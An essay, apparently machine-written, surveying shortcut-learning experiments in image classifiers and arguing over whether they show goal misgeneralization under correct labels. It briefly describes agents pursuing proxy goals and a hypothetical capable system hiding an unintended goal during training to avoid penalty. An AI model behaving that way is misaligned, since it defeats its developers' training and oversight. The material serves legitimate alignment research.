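# Shortcut learning with correct labels as evidence for goal misgeneralization

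## The claim and the terms it depends on

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets the right answers in training by using a feature other than the one its designers intended. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, provide the clearest examples. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, count these examples as evidence of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its capabilities when conditions change but uses them for an unintended goal.

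The standard example is Waterbirds, a collection of pictures introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Species alone determines the label. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other birds are labeled "landbird". In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A network trained on these pictures does very well on new ones with the usual pairing, but it may well label a gull in front of a bamboo forest "landbird".

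The network fails this way even when its training labels are correct. A gull in the training set is labeled "waterbird" whether the background is sea or forest. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that the original release mislabeled some landbirds as waterbirds because of similar species names. They corrected those labels and removed pictures with extra birds, which reduced the failure but did not eliminate it.

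Some alignment researchers conclude from cases like this that a system can receive only correct feedback in training and still end up pursuing something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes this claim about systems trained by reward. It says that optimizing an objective does not guarantee that the model will pursue that objective rather than a proxy, meaning something that correlated with the objective during training. Extending the claim to a bird classifier requires further argument, and how much depends on what several of the terms mean.

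### How training works, and what it leaves open

Supervised training, the method behind these classifiers, starts from a set of n examples, each pairing an input x (here a picture) with a label y. A true label is one that correctly names what is in the picture. The network is a function with very many adjustable parameters, together written θ, and for each picture it outputs a probability for every possible label. A loss function ℓ turns those probabilities into a penalty. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the training label. If the label is "waterbird" and the network gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if the network gave it 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

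The training objective is the quantity that training lowers, here the average loss over the labelled training set:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

To lower the loss, the computer takes a small batch of pictures (128 at a time for the bird classifier), works out which way to move each parameter to reduce it on that batch, moves them all slightly, and takes the next batch. Sagawa and colleagues went through the whole bird collection 300 times this way. The loss is calculated from the pictures and their labels, and nothing in the formula specifies that the label is about the bird.

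The images contain more than one feature that predicts the label. The core feature is the one the label refers to, here the bird's shape and plumage. A shortcut is any other feature that predicts the label in the training data, such as the water behind a waterbird. Shortcuts also occur in data that nobody designed to contain them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples, including a network that failed on cows away from grassland and a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. (The paper uses "shortcut" for the decision rule and "shortcut feature" for the feature it relies on.) In a conflict image, the shortcut and the core feature indicate different labels, as with a gull in a forest or a woodpecker over a lake.

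In one version of Waterbirds, the training set has no conflict images, so every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. *AIM* (2025) describes this as the hardest setting of the test. A rule that sorts the pictures by bird and a rule that sorts them by background give the same answer on every training picture, so they have the same loss. Neither lowering the average loss further nor adding more pictures of the same kind makes training favor one rule over the other. This is underspecification, which means that several different functions fit the training data equally well.

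The 5% of exceptions in the usual version do not reliably prevent a network from relying on the background. A rule that used background alone would get about 240 of the 4,795 training pictures wrong, and these mistakes would raise the loss. But the exceptions make up only a twentieth of the average, and a large network can in effect memorize them while using the background for the other pictures, without learning to recognise birds. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified its training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and background where it did worst, was 60.0%. An average that weights each combination by how common it was in training mostly hides this lower figure.

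The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test a network on data held out from training. This catches a network that has only memorized its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because held-out data from the same source contains the same shortcut. Detecting the shortcut requires a distribution shift (a difference between the training inputs and the inputs encountered in use) that breaks the link between the shortcut and the label.

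Geirhos and colleagues show the whole sequence in a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have sorted these pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been relying on position.

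The data cannot explain why the model learned position, since all three rules fit. The explanation has to lie in the inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to find some fitting functions rather than others. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across an image, could not have learned this shortcut. With the same pictures, labels and loss, it would have learned a different rule.

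### Wrong goals, lost capabilities and bad feedback

Only some failures under distribution shift involve a system's goals. In capability misgeneralization, the system stops acting competently, while in goal misgeneralization it remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) illustrates goal misgeneralization with a scheduling chatbot whose user arranged meetings only at restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic. The chatbot learns to book restaurants rather than wherever the user would like to meet. It remains good at scheduling and at persuading people, and can use both skills to pursue the wrong goal.

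*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) introduced goal misgeneralization to a general audience, alongside a technical paper that defined it formally. A companion post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, describes an experiment that failed to produce a clear example. The team tried to show that a language model used to summarizing news would come to treat stating real-world facts as important, and so would invent some when summarizing essays that had none. The model did sometimes make things up, but the team's overall impression was that "it does weird stuff". They saw no sign that it was competently pursuing a goal, and they left the example out.

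Specification gaming is a different diagnosis. A specification is what designers supply to express what they want, such as a reward function, a set of labels or an instruction. Whether it also includes the choice of training data is disputed. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, 2023). The bird case would qualify if hurried annotators had glanced at the scenery and labelled every gull in a forest "landbird", because a network that relied on the background would then be giving the answers the labels specified.

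This is why researchers want examples with no errors in the reward or labels. If the feedback was wrong, it can be fixed by relabelling the gulls or rewriting the reward function. If the system went wrong despite correct feedback, better feedback on the same examples will not help. The remedy must then be different training inputs, a model with a different inductive bias, or methods for finding out what a network has learned by examining its internals, which Shah and colleagues suggest as one line of work. They explain why the distinction worries them by describing two hypothetical, very capable systems. One does what its designers intend, while the other has a different goal but is clever enough to know that showing it would bring a penalty. Both behave identically in training, so a specification that rewards only intended behaviour could produce either one.

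In practice it can be hard to tell which diagnosis applies. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would still explain how best to rob a grocery store. The model may have learned the wrong goal, but OpenAI had also told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that InstructGPT's developers guessed some raters would have scored such an answer high and others low. By the post's own test, the diagnosis depends on how raters would have scored a polite refusal, which is a hypothetical question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes incorrect inputs to training from flawed cognition with other causes, and warns that the two "may not be clearly separable".

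The bird labels, by contrast, are easy to check, since anyone with a field guide can confirm that a photograph shows a gull. This makes the classifier cases appealing as evidence, if they count as goal misgeneralization at all, because nobody has to reconstruct what a rater would have thought.

### What an existence proof can and cannot show

People who cite these cases often call them an existence proof. In mathematics, where the phrase comes from, an existence proof shows that at least one object of some kind exists, most simply by producing one. In alignment, it means producing a trained system that has the failure in question. A single system that was trained on correct feedback but ended up with a different goal refutes the claim that such training always produces the intended goal, even if the experimenters set out to find that failure.

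According to the companion post, some of the published examples had to be adjusted before they showed the failure. In one, the team wanted a simulated agent to learn to pick up shields against monsters, and to keep doing so later, when it should have been gathering apples. At first it learned to run away from the monsters instead, so the team made the monsters faster. "Lots of other things" that they tried never became good enough to publish. Two of the examples, including InstructGPT, needed no adjustment. Waterbirds, like the shield example, was staged, since its makers chose the 95% themselves. The examples still prove that the failure is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is or how much harm it would do in a system that matters.

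To show that goal misgeneralization can happen under correct feedback, an example must have correct feedback, a goal, competence that survives the distribution shift, and a mismatch between the goal and what the designers intended. Label accuracy is a strength of the classifier cases and a weakness of many other examples. Critics question whether the classifier cases meet the other three requirements, and whether accurate labels are enough to count as "correct feedback".

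### Where opinion divides

One dispute is over whether correct labels amount to a correct specification. Each gull is labeled correctly, but the designers also chose which pictures to show, and that choice left the background available as a shortcut. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that goal misgeneralization can happen even when people specify the goal perfectly, but also that misspecification is often due to under-specification, so the bird classifier could count as an example of either. An Alignment Forum post, *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, goes further and argues that if the optimization succeeded, a failure to generalize from training to deployment is always a fault in the objective the designers set (the "outer" part of the problem), never in what the model made of it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness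 against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which still uses Waterbirds as a test, includes a prompt that asks a model able to read both text and images whether a picture shows a landbird or a waterbird, and tells it to ignore the background, which a training label cannot do.

People also disagree about whether a learned feature is a goal. Shah and colleagues maintain that goal misgeneralization can occur in any learning system. On that view, even a bird classifier that only outputs one word has a goal, which is whatever its outputs track. Others would keep the word for systems that choose among actions to bring something about, such as the scheduling chatbot, which argues with its user and books tables. They would say the classifier has made a mistake but has no goal.

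The remaining question is whether the result carries over to agents, systems that act in an environment over many steps, which alignment researchers mostly worry about. There are already examples of goal misgeneralization in agents. In the best known, an agent in the video game CoinRun was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level. The classifier examples have cleaner labels, but how much they add depends on whether the process that makes a classifier rely on a water background would also make an agent pursue the wrong goal.

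## What the classifier experiments found and whether their labels were true

People who argue about these cases usually rely on one-line summaries, such as a classifier that misses cows on beaches or one that recognizes horses by a copyright notice. Some of the papers behind them report controlled experiments, while others offer an illustration or a passing observation. The labels range from species names that biologists assigned to diagnoses that software extracted from radiologists' notes. The original experiments date from 2016 to 2022, so the models are small and old by the standards of 2026. They can still provide an existence proof, which needs only one real case, as long as that case is described accurately.

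### Photographs that nobody staged

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with the cow on the beach as an illustration, but the paper is about something else. It shows three photographs of cows with the top five tags that a commercial service, ClarifAI.com, returned for each. The tags for cows in a pasture included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. The tags for a beach scene were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, also by the water, was tagged "mammal" but not "cow". The figure doesn't describe the pictures or labels that ClarifAI used in training, so it can't show that true labels produced the failure. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues cite the paper for the problem of telling cows from camels, but Beery and colleagues never trained a classifier on that problem.

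They did measure whether a classifier still recognizes an animal when the camera is somewhere new. Their pictures came from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a short burst of pictures when triggered by heat or motion. A trap stays in one place, so its pictures all have much the same background. The team used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a network on 13,553 of them, from ten locations. The network had already learned from ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled photographs, as had many of the networks in this section. It got 19.06% of the animals wrong on other days at the same ten locations and 41.04% wrong at nine new locations.

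The obvious explanation is that the network relied on the scenery. Each location has its own mix of species, so recognizing the place would help identify the animal. When the team cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, which suggests that scenery caused part of it.

But the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The cameras also differed in type and lighting (some used infrared, others a white flash), and some mistakes seem to reflect ordinary difficulty, such as mistaking a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon. The experiment didn't test the same animals against different backgrounds, so it shows a failure under distribution shift but doesn't identify a shortcut as the cause. Adding training images from the same locations hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped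 animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

The labels are among the best of any case here. Experts sorted the pictures by species, and when a frame was too dark or blurred, they followed the animal through the rest of the burst. At least three crowd workers, who already knew which species to look for, then drew boxes around the animals in each picture. A label made this way can be true even when the frame shows little more than a tail. Researchers still use the collection. *WildIng* (2026) pairs it with pictures from the African savanna to study what happens when a wildlife model is used in another region.

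The horse classifier is a much clearer case of a shortcut. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. (Clever Hans was a horse that people around 1900 believed could count, but he was responding to cues from his questioners.) The photographs came from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the ones of horses very often had a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues found one in about a fifth of the images containing horses, at the bottom or bottom left. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the watermarks.

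The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a neural network. It describes small patches of a picture by their light and dark gradients and compares them with 256 typical patterns. It does this separately for eight areas of the picture, which makes it easy to give one corner a large weight. A linear support vector machine then adds up the results with learned weights to decide whether the picture contains a horse. The model's average precision on horses, which measures how well it ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.45%. A deep network scored 81.60%, so the scores gave no sign that the two worked differently.

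Lapuschkin and colleagues found the difference by dividing each output score among the pixels, so that the contributions add up to the score. For the Fisher vector model, much of the score for "horse" came from the corner with the tag. To check this, they edited some pictures. The model missed the horse when they removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it output "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. Removing the tag from the horse photograph hardly changed the deep network's output. Since the edits changed only the tag, they show directly that it affected the Fisher vector model's answer. However, they were made on example pictures and don't measure accuracy on a whole test set edited in this way.

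The tag was only one of the model's cues. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. When the team grouped the pixel maps automatically, they found that the model also responded to horses with riders and to the hurdles at riding events. The model relied on water to recognize boats, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

Deep networks can also learn shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues think that earlier training on ImageNet, which has separate categories for zebras and sorrel horses, protected this one, but it still had a shortcut of its own. To make the pictures square, the team had padded them by repeating the border pixels, and pictures of aeroplanes usually got plain blue padding. The network came to use this padding as evidence of an aeroplane, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The team had introduced the shortcut by accident while preparing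 correctly labeled pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues did not audit the benchmark's labels, but an audit would probably change little for the tag. Anyone can see that the tagged pictures contain horses, so the labels that made the tag a useful cue were true.

### Backgrounds that the experimenters chose

Lapuschkin and colleagues mention a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow as another example of a model learning an artifact. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built that classifier to be bad. They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of an existing network. On 60 more pictures, it output "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

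The experiment measured how 27 graduate students judged the classifier. Before seeing which parts of the pictures it used, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the classifier's behavior but report no test in which they added or removed snow. They also give no source for the animal labels, though the labels were very likely true because the pictures were few and all chosen by hand. But with only 20 examples and a perfect shortcut, the classifier had little chance of learning to recognize the animals themselves, so the case is weak evidence about training on realistic data.

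The same paper includes a less famous example, involving text rather than pictures, in which the researchers did not deliberately create the shortcut. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94.0% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects. The messages had headers and author names that revealed the group. When the researchers removed many of these features by hand and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the messages and rose to 69.0% on the web pages. This is good evidence of a shortcut, since removing the features improved accuracy on the web pages, which lacked them.

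Sagawa and colleagues also staged the pictures in Waterbirds, but they did so to measure how backgrounds affect a classifier. They took the birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), where each photograph comes with a species name and an outline of the bird, and the backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. The 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of the waterbirds in the training set, so there must be about 1,060 waterbirds on water, 3,500 landbirds on land and 180 landbirds on water. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 pictures in the validation set and 5,794 in the test set. In both, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water, so the test set can be used to compare a classifier's accuracy on the same kinds of bird on either background.

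Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, which raises a doubt about the worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Perhaps the network did badly on waterbirds on land because waterbirds were rare, and the land had little to do with it. The published average makes this very unlikely. It weights each group by its share of the training set, and at 97.3% it leaves 2.7 points of error to go around. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, they account for about half a point (1.17% of the weight, with 40% wrong). Even if all the remaining error fell on waterbirds on water, which have about 22% of the weight, their error rate would be

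$$\frac{2.7 - 0.0117 \times 40}{0.22} \approx 10\%.$$

So the network recognized about 90% or more of waterbirds on water, but 60% of those on land. The rarity of waterbirds in training can't explain this difference, because both groups are waterbirds.

The size of the failure depends heavily on the training settings. After one pass through the training set instead of 300, the network's worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, although its average accuracy was still 93.8%. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, its worst-group accuracy was 21.3% and its average was 95.7%. In that run, it correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst training group, or 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land, because the penalty kept it from memorizing these exceptions.

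Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which nobody had planted the correlation. The network had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the Waterbirds result, because nobody controlled what else differed between the groups. The labels are also harder to verify than a bird's species, because hair color is partly a matter of judgment.

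The mislabeled landbirds in the original Waterbirds affect both training and testing. Because backgrounds were chosen according to the label, these birds usually appeared on water in training, so their wrong label matched the background. The feedback on those pictures was therefore wrong and favored using the background. In testing, if a network correctly outputs "landbird" for a mislabeled landbird on land, the scoring counts this as a mistake on a waterbird on land, which lowers the accuracy figure usually quoted.

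After Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and removed pictures whose background scenes, taken from Places, already contained birds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% and an average of 94.0%. The corrected labels may not account for the whole rise from 60%, because the team made both changes at once and compared its result with one from another laboratory, that of Sagawa and colleagues. Training settings alone had moved Sagawa and colleagues' figure between 6.7% and 60.0%.

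The remaining gap of about 13 points is harder to interpret than the original one, because the arithmetic above no longer rules out the rarity of waterbirds as an explanation. There is some further evidence that the network relied on the wrong features. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues hid the parts of each training picture that had contributed most to the network's answer, then trained the network for one more pass. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.4% even though the proportions of the two classes were unchanged, while average accuracy fell slightly to 93.0%.

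Even the corrected labels depend on the species names in CUB. In *Building a Bird Recognition App and Large Scale Dataset with Citizen Scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) worked with bird experts and found that at least 4% of the class labels in CUB and ImageNet were wrong. Most of the errors in CUB probably don't matter here, because a gull labeled as the wrong species of gull is still correctly labeled "waterbird".

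*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Background Challenge, which applies the same cut-and-paste method to a correlation that nobody planted. It uses ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and fish. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that a standard deep network correctly classified 96.3% of the original pictures, 89.8% when the object was pasted onto another background from its own category, and 75.6% when it was pasted onto a random background. Any damage from the cut edges should affect both edited versions, so the further drop of 14 points with random backgrounds shows that the background itself made a difference.

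Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. They used software to find suspicious labels and had people check them. Many such errors would disappear in the Background Challenge, since a beagle labeled as a basset hound is still a dog. The remaining errors are unlikely to explain the result, because errors in the test labels would affect both pasted versions alike, and errors in the training labels would produce this pattern only if they were correlated with the background.

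### Hospitals and rulers

The pneumonia study provides some of the strongest evidence of a shortcut, but its labels are among the weakest. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third source in Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

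The network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so much of its combined score of 0.931 must have come from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's. That ranking does not help doctors at either hospital.

To test this explanation, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from either hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. Only the split between the hospitals varied:

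| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on images from the same two hospitals. In Indiana the unbalanced networks did worse than the balanced one. This intervention on the training data strongly suggests that the networks relied on which hospital an image came from. The Indiana set had only 39 positive cases, so its figures are uncertain (the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730). The team also did not edit the X-rays to see whether a patient's score changed.

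It is less clear how the pneumonia networks recognized the hospital. The well-known finding about the metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, comes from a separate network. The team trained that network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. The token strongly influenced it, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify NIH with confidence. The pneumonia networks could have used any of these cues.

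Zech and colleagues warn that testing at other hospitals would not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and in the NIH data the tubes often appear in images with that diagnosis. A network that learned to detect the tube might do well at any hospital and still miss the patients who need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

All the pneumonia labels came from written radiology reports. Curators read the Indiana reports, and software processed the NIH reports. For Mount Sinai, the team labeled 405 reports by hand and used them to train a program that labeled the rest. They acknowledge that their method assigned positive labels more liberally than the others, because it counted a report as positive when the radiologist mentioned the finding as a possibility. Two similar X-rays with similar reports could therefore have different labels depending on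 the hospital. To that extent, training rewarded the network for using the hospital to predict which labeling rule applied. Even a perfect reading of the report would not establish whether a patient had pneumonia, because the diagnosis also requires clinical signs that an X-ray doesn't show.

The evidence about rulers in pictures of skin lesions is much weaker. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) noted that their classifier was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Malignant lesions in their data more often had rulers beside them, presumably because dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them. They mentioned this only briefly and did not report an experiment that removed the rulers. A biopsy can settle whether a lesion is malignant, so these labels can be as reliable as any in this section if every lesion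 was biopsied.

### A label with no core feature

In *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, labeled 730 of them as criminals, and reported that a neural network could tell the groups apart with nearly 90% accuracy. The photographs of criminals came from the police, and the others came from the internet. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov (2017) pointed out that the non-criminals in the published examples seem to be smiling slightly, while the criminals are not. The network may have learned to detect a facial expression, or some other difference between the two sources.

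The smile isn't a shortcut like the water background, because a shortcut substitutes for a core feature and here there isn't one. "Waterbird" refers to a kind of bird that is visible in the picture, while "criminal" refers at best to something a man did and a court established. Some of the pictures were of wanted suspects, for whom there was no court decision. Nobody could make a conflict image either, because that would need a face that shows its owner to be a criminal. If the label doesn't name anything in the picture, a better classifier could not have learned the intended feature from it, and the case can't show what happens under correct feedback.

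### Which cases have true labels

The table compares the cases by their labels, where the correlation came from, and whether anyone tested the effect of changing the shortcut.

| Case | Were the labels verified? | Correlation planted or found? | Reliance on the shortcut shown by intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | No; the service's training labels are unknown | Unknown | No |
| Camera traps | Yes, experts sorted the images | Found | No; the camera, lighting and location changed together |
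| Waterbirds, original | No; some landbirds had the wrong label | Planted | Yes, test birds of each class appear on both backgrounds |
| Waterbirds, corrected | Yes, after a partial audit | Planted | Yes, but the remaining gap is smaller and harder to interpret |
| Background Challenge | Only for ImageNet in general; about 6% wrong | Found | Yes, by replacing the background |
| Horse and source tag | No formal audit, but easy to check by eye | Found | Yes, on example pictures |
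| Wolf and husky | Not reported; 20 hand-picked pictures | Planted | No, only observed on 60 more pictures |
| Rulers and skin lesions | Not established | Found | No |
| Pneumonia and hospital | No; labels came from written reports, under different rules | Found, then varied on purpose | Yes, in the training data but not in the images |
| "Criminality" from faces | Not possible from the picture | Found | No |

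Corrected Waterbirds, the horse classifier and the Background Challenge remain examples of a shortcut learned from labels that were true, or close enough to true that the errors can't plausibly explain the result. The wolf and husky classifier is probably another example, but it shows only that a classifier can fail this way when someone sets it up to. Among the stronger cases, only corrected Waterbirds has both rechecked labels and controlled backgrounds. The correlations in the horse classifier and the Background Challenge arose by accident, but nobody audited the training labels for this purpose. This is a modest weakness, because label errors would weaken the argument only if they lined up with the shortcut.

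## The view that these are goal misgeneralization under correct feedback

Shah and colleagues make the fullest case for counting shortcut classifiers as goal misgeneralization. Their examples include systems trained with and without rewards. In one example, an agent trained by reward has to visit colored spheres in a set order. During training, an expert visits them in that order, and the agent learns to follow the expert. When the researchers substituted an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe that it was getting negative reward.

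Another example involves no reward. Gopher, a language model, received ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns whose values the model has to ask for. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked the user a question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

The team extends this idea to classifiers, which also learn from correct examples. In Appendix B.2 of its technical paper, it writes that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". A spurious correlation is a link between a shortcut and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. A table there sorts four cases by intended goal, misgeneralized goal and capability. In these terms, the bird classifier's intended goal is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, its misgeneralized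 goal is to tell water from land, and its capability is recognizing birds. For the horse classifier, the misgeneralized goal would be to find the copyright tag.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes goal misgeneralization as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data", which allows this reading and fits the bird classifier well. But the report presents this as one way a model acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and its example is the agent that ignored the coin.

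### The definition

The technical paper starts from ordinary machine learning. Training picks a function $f_\theta$ from a large family by means of a scoring function $s$, which measures how well the function does on the training data. For a classifier, $s$ could be the average loss with its sign reversed, so that a higher score is better. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two parameter settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well in training but behave differently at test:

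$$s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{train}}) \text{ and } s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{train}}) \text{ both high}, \qquad f_{\theta_1} \neq f_{\theta_2} \text{ on } D_{\text{test}}.$$

In the bird case, $\theta_1$ might sort the pictures by bird, while $\theta_2$ might sort them by background and memorize the exceptions. Training could produce either one, depending on inductive bias and on chance, such as the parameters' random initial values.

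So far, the definition covers any failure to generalize, including plain incompetence, so two more definitions narrow it. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training. The paper calls this definition of capability provisional. A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the behavior can be viewed as solving the corresponding task, without further tuning.

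Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of pursuing the intended goal but its behavior is consistent with a different goal.

The paper also lists three requirements for its examples, numbered P1 to P3:

- **Misgeneralization (P1).** The model behaves well in the training setting and badly in the test setting.
- **Robust capabilities (P2).** The model visibly keeps clear capabilities in the test setting, despite the bad behavior.
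- **Attributable goal (P3).** There is some non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible in the test setting.

### Whether the bird classifier meets the requirements

The bird classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained easily meets the first condition, because it classified its training images correctly but misclassified 40% of the test images in the group where it did worst.

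The second requirement is less obviously met, because a network that mistakes a gull for a landbird might just be bad at recognizing gulls. To test this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures. They trained a network on each version, then tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same kinds of birds against a plain gray background.

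| Training pictures with the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had never seen a conflict image. It misclassified most of the worst group, where the backgrounds were misleading, but on gray backgrounds it recognized the birds almost as well as a network trained only on such images, which scored 95.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues probably used the original species labels, which include some mistakes, but those mistakes would lower the scores on gray backgrounds too, so they can't explain a gap of more than 55 points.

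A second experiment comes closer to the definition of "capable". The last layer of a network combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers of a trained network unchanged and replaced the last one with a new layer, trained on a small set of pictures in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. This counts as quick tuning, since it only involves fitting a logistic regression on part of a validation set of 1,199 pictures. The network already contained the information about the birds but had given too much weight to the background.

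*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports this result but also limits it. The paper compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimization, which Sagawa and colleagues developed to improve accuracy on the group where a model does worst. After the researchers retrained the last layer, both methods did about equally well, so the robust method's advantage came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features.

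*Freeze then Train* (2022) shows when the result should fail. According to its theory, ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature predicts the label with much less unavoidable error than the shortcut does. Otherwise the learned features can be worse than those the network had before training on the task. Bird species easily meets this condition because it determines the label. Whether the condition holds for the pneumonia networks is an open question, because an X-ray doesn't reliably predict what a radiologist's report will contain.

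The bird classifier had learned from ImageNet first, so it may have been able to recognize birds before it saw any Waterbirds pictures. The definition does not cover the source of a skill, but Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller network that they did not pretrain. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder image below, which showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, the network relied on it entirely and got every picture in the worst group wrong. The researchers could still recover the content of the bottom half from the network's features with high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not reliably for the cars and trucks.

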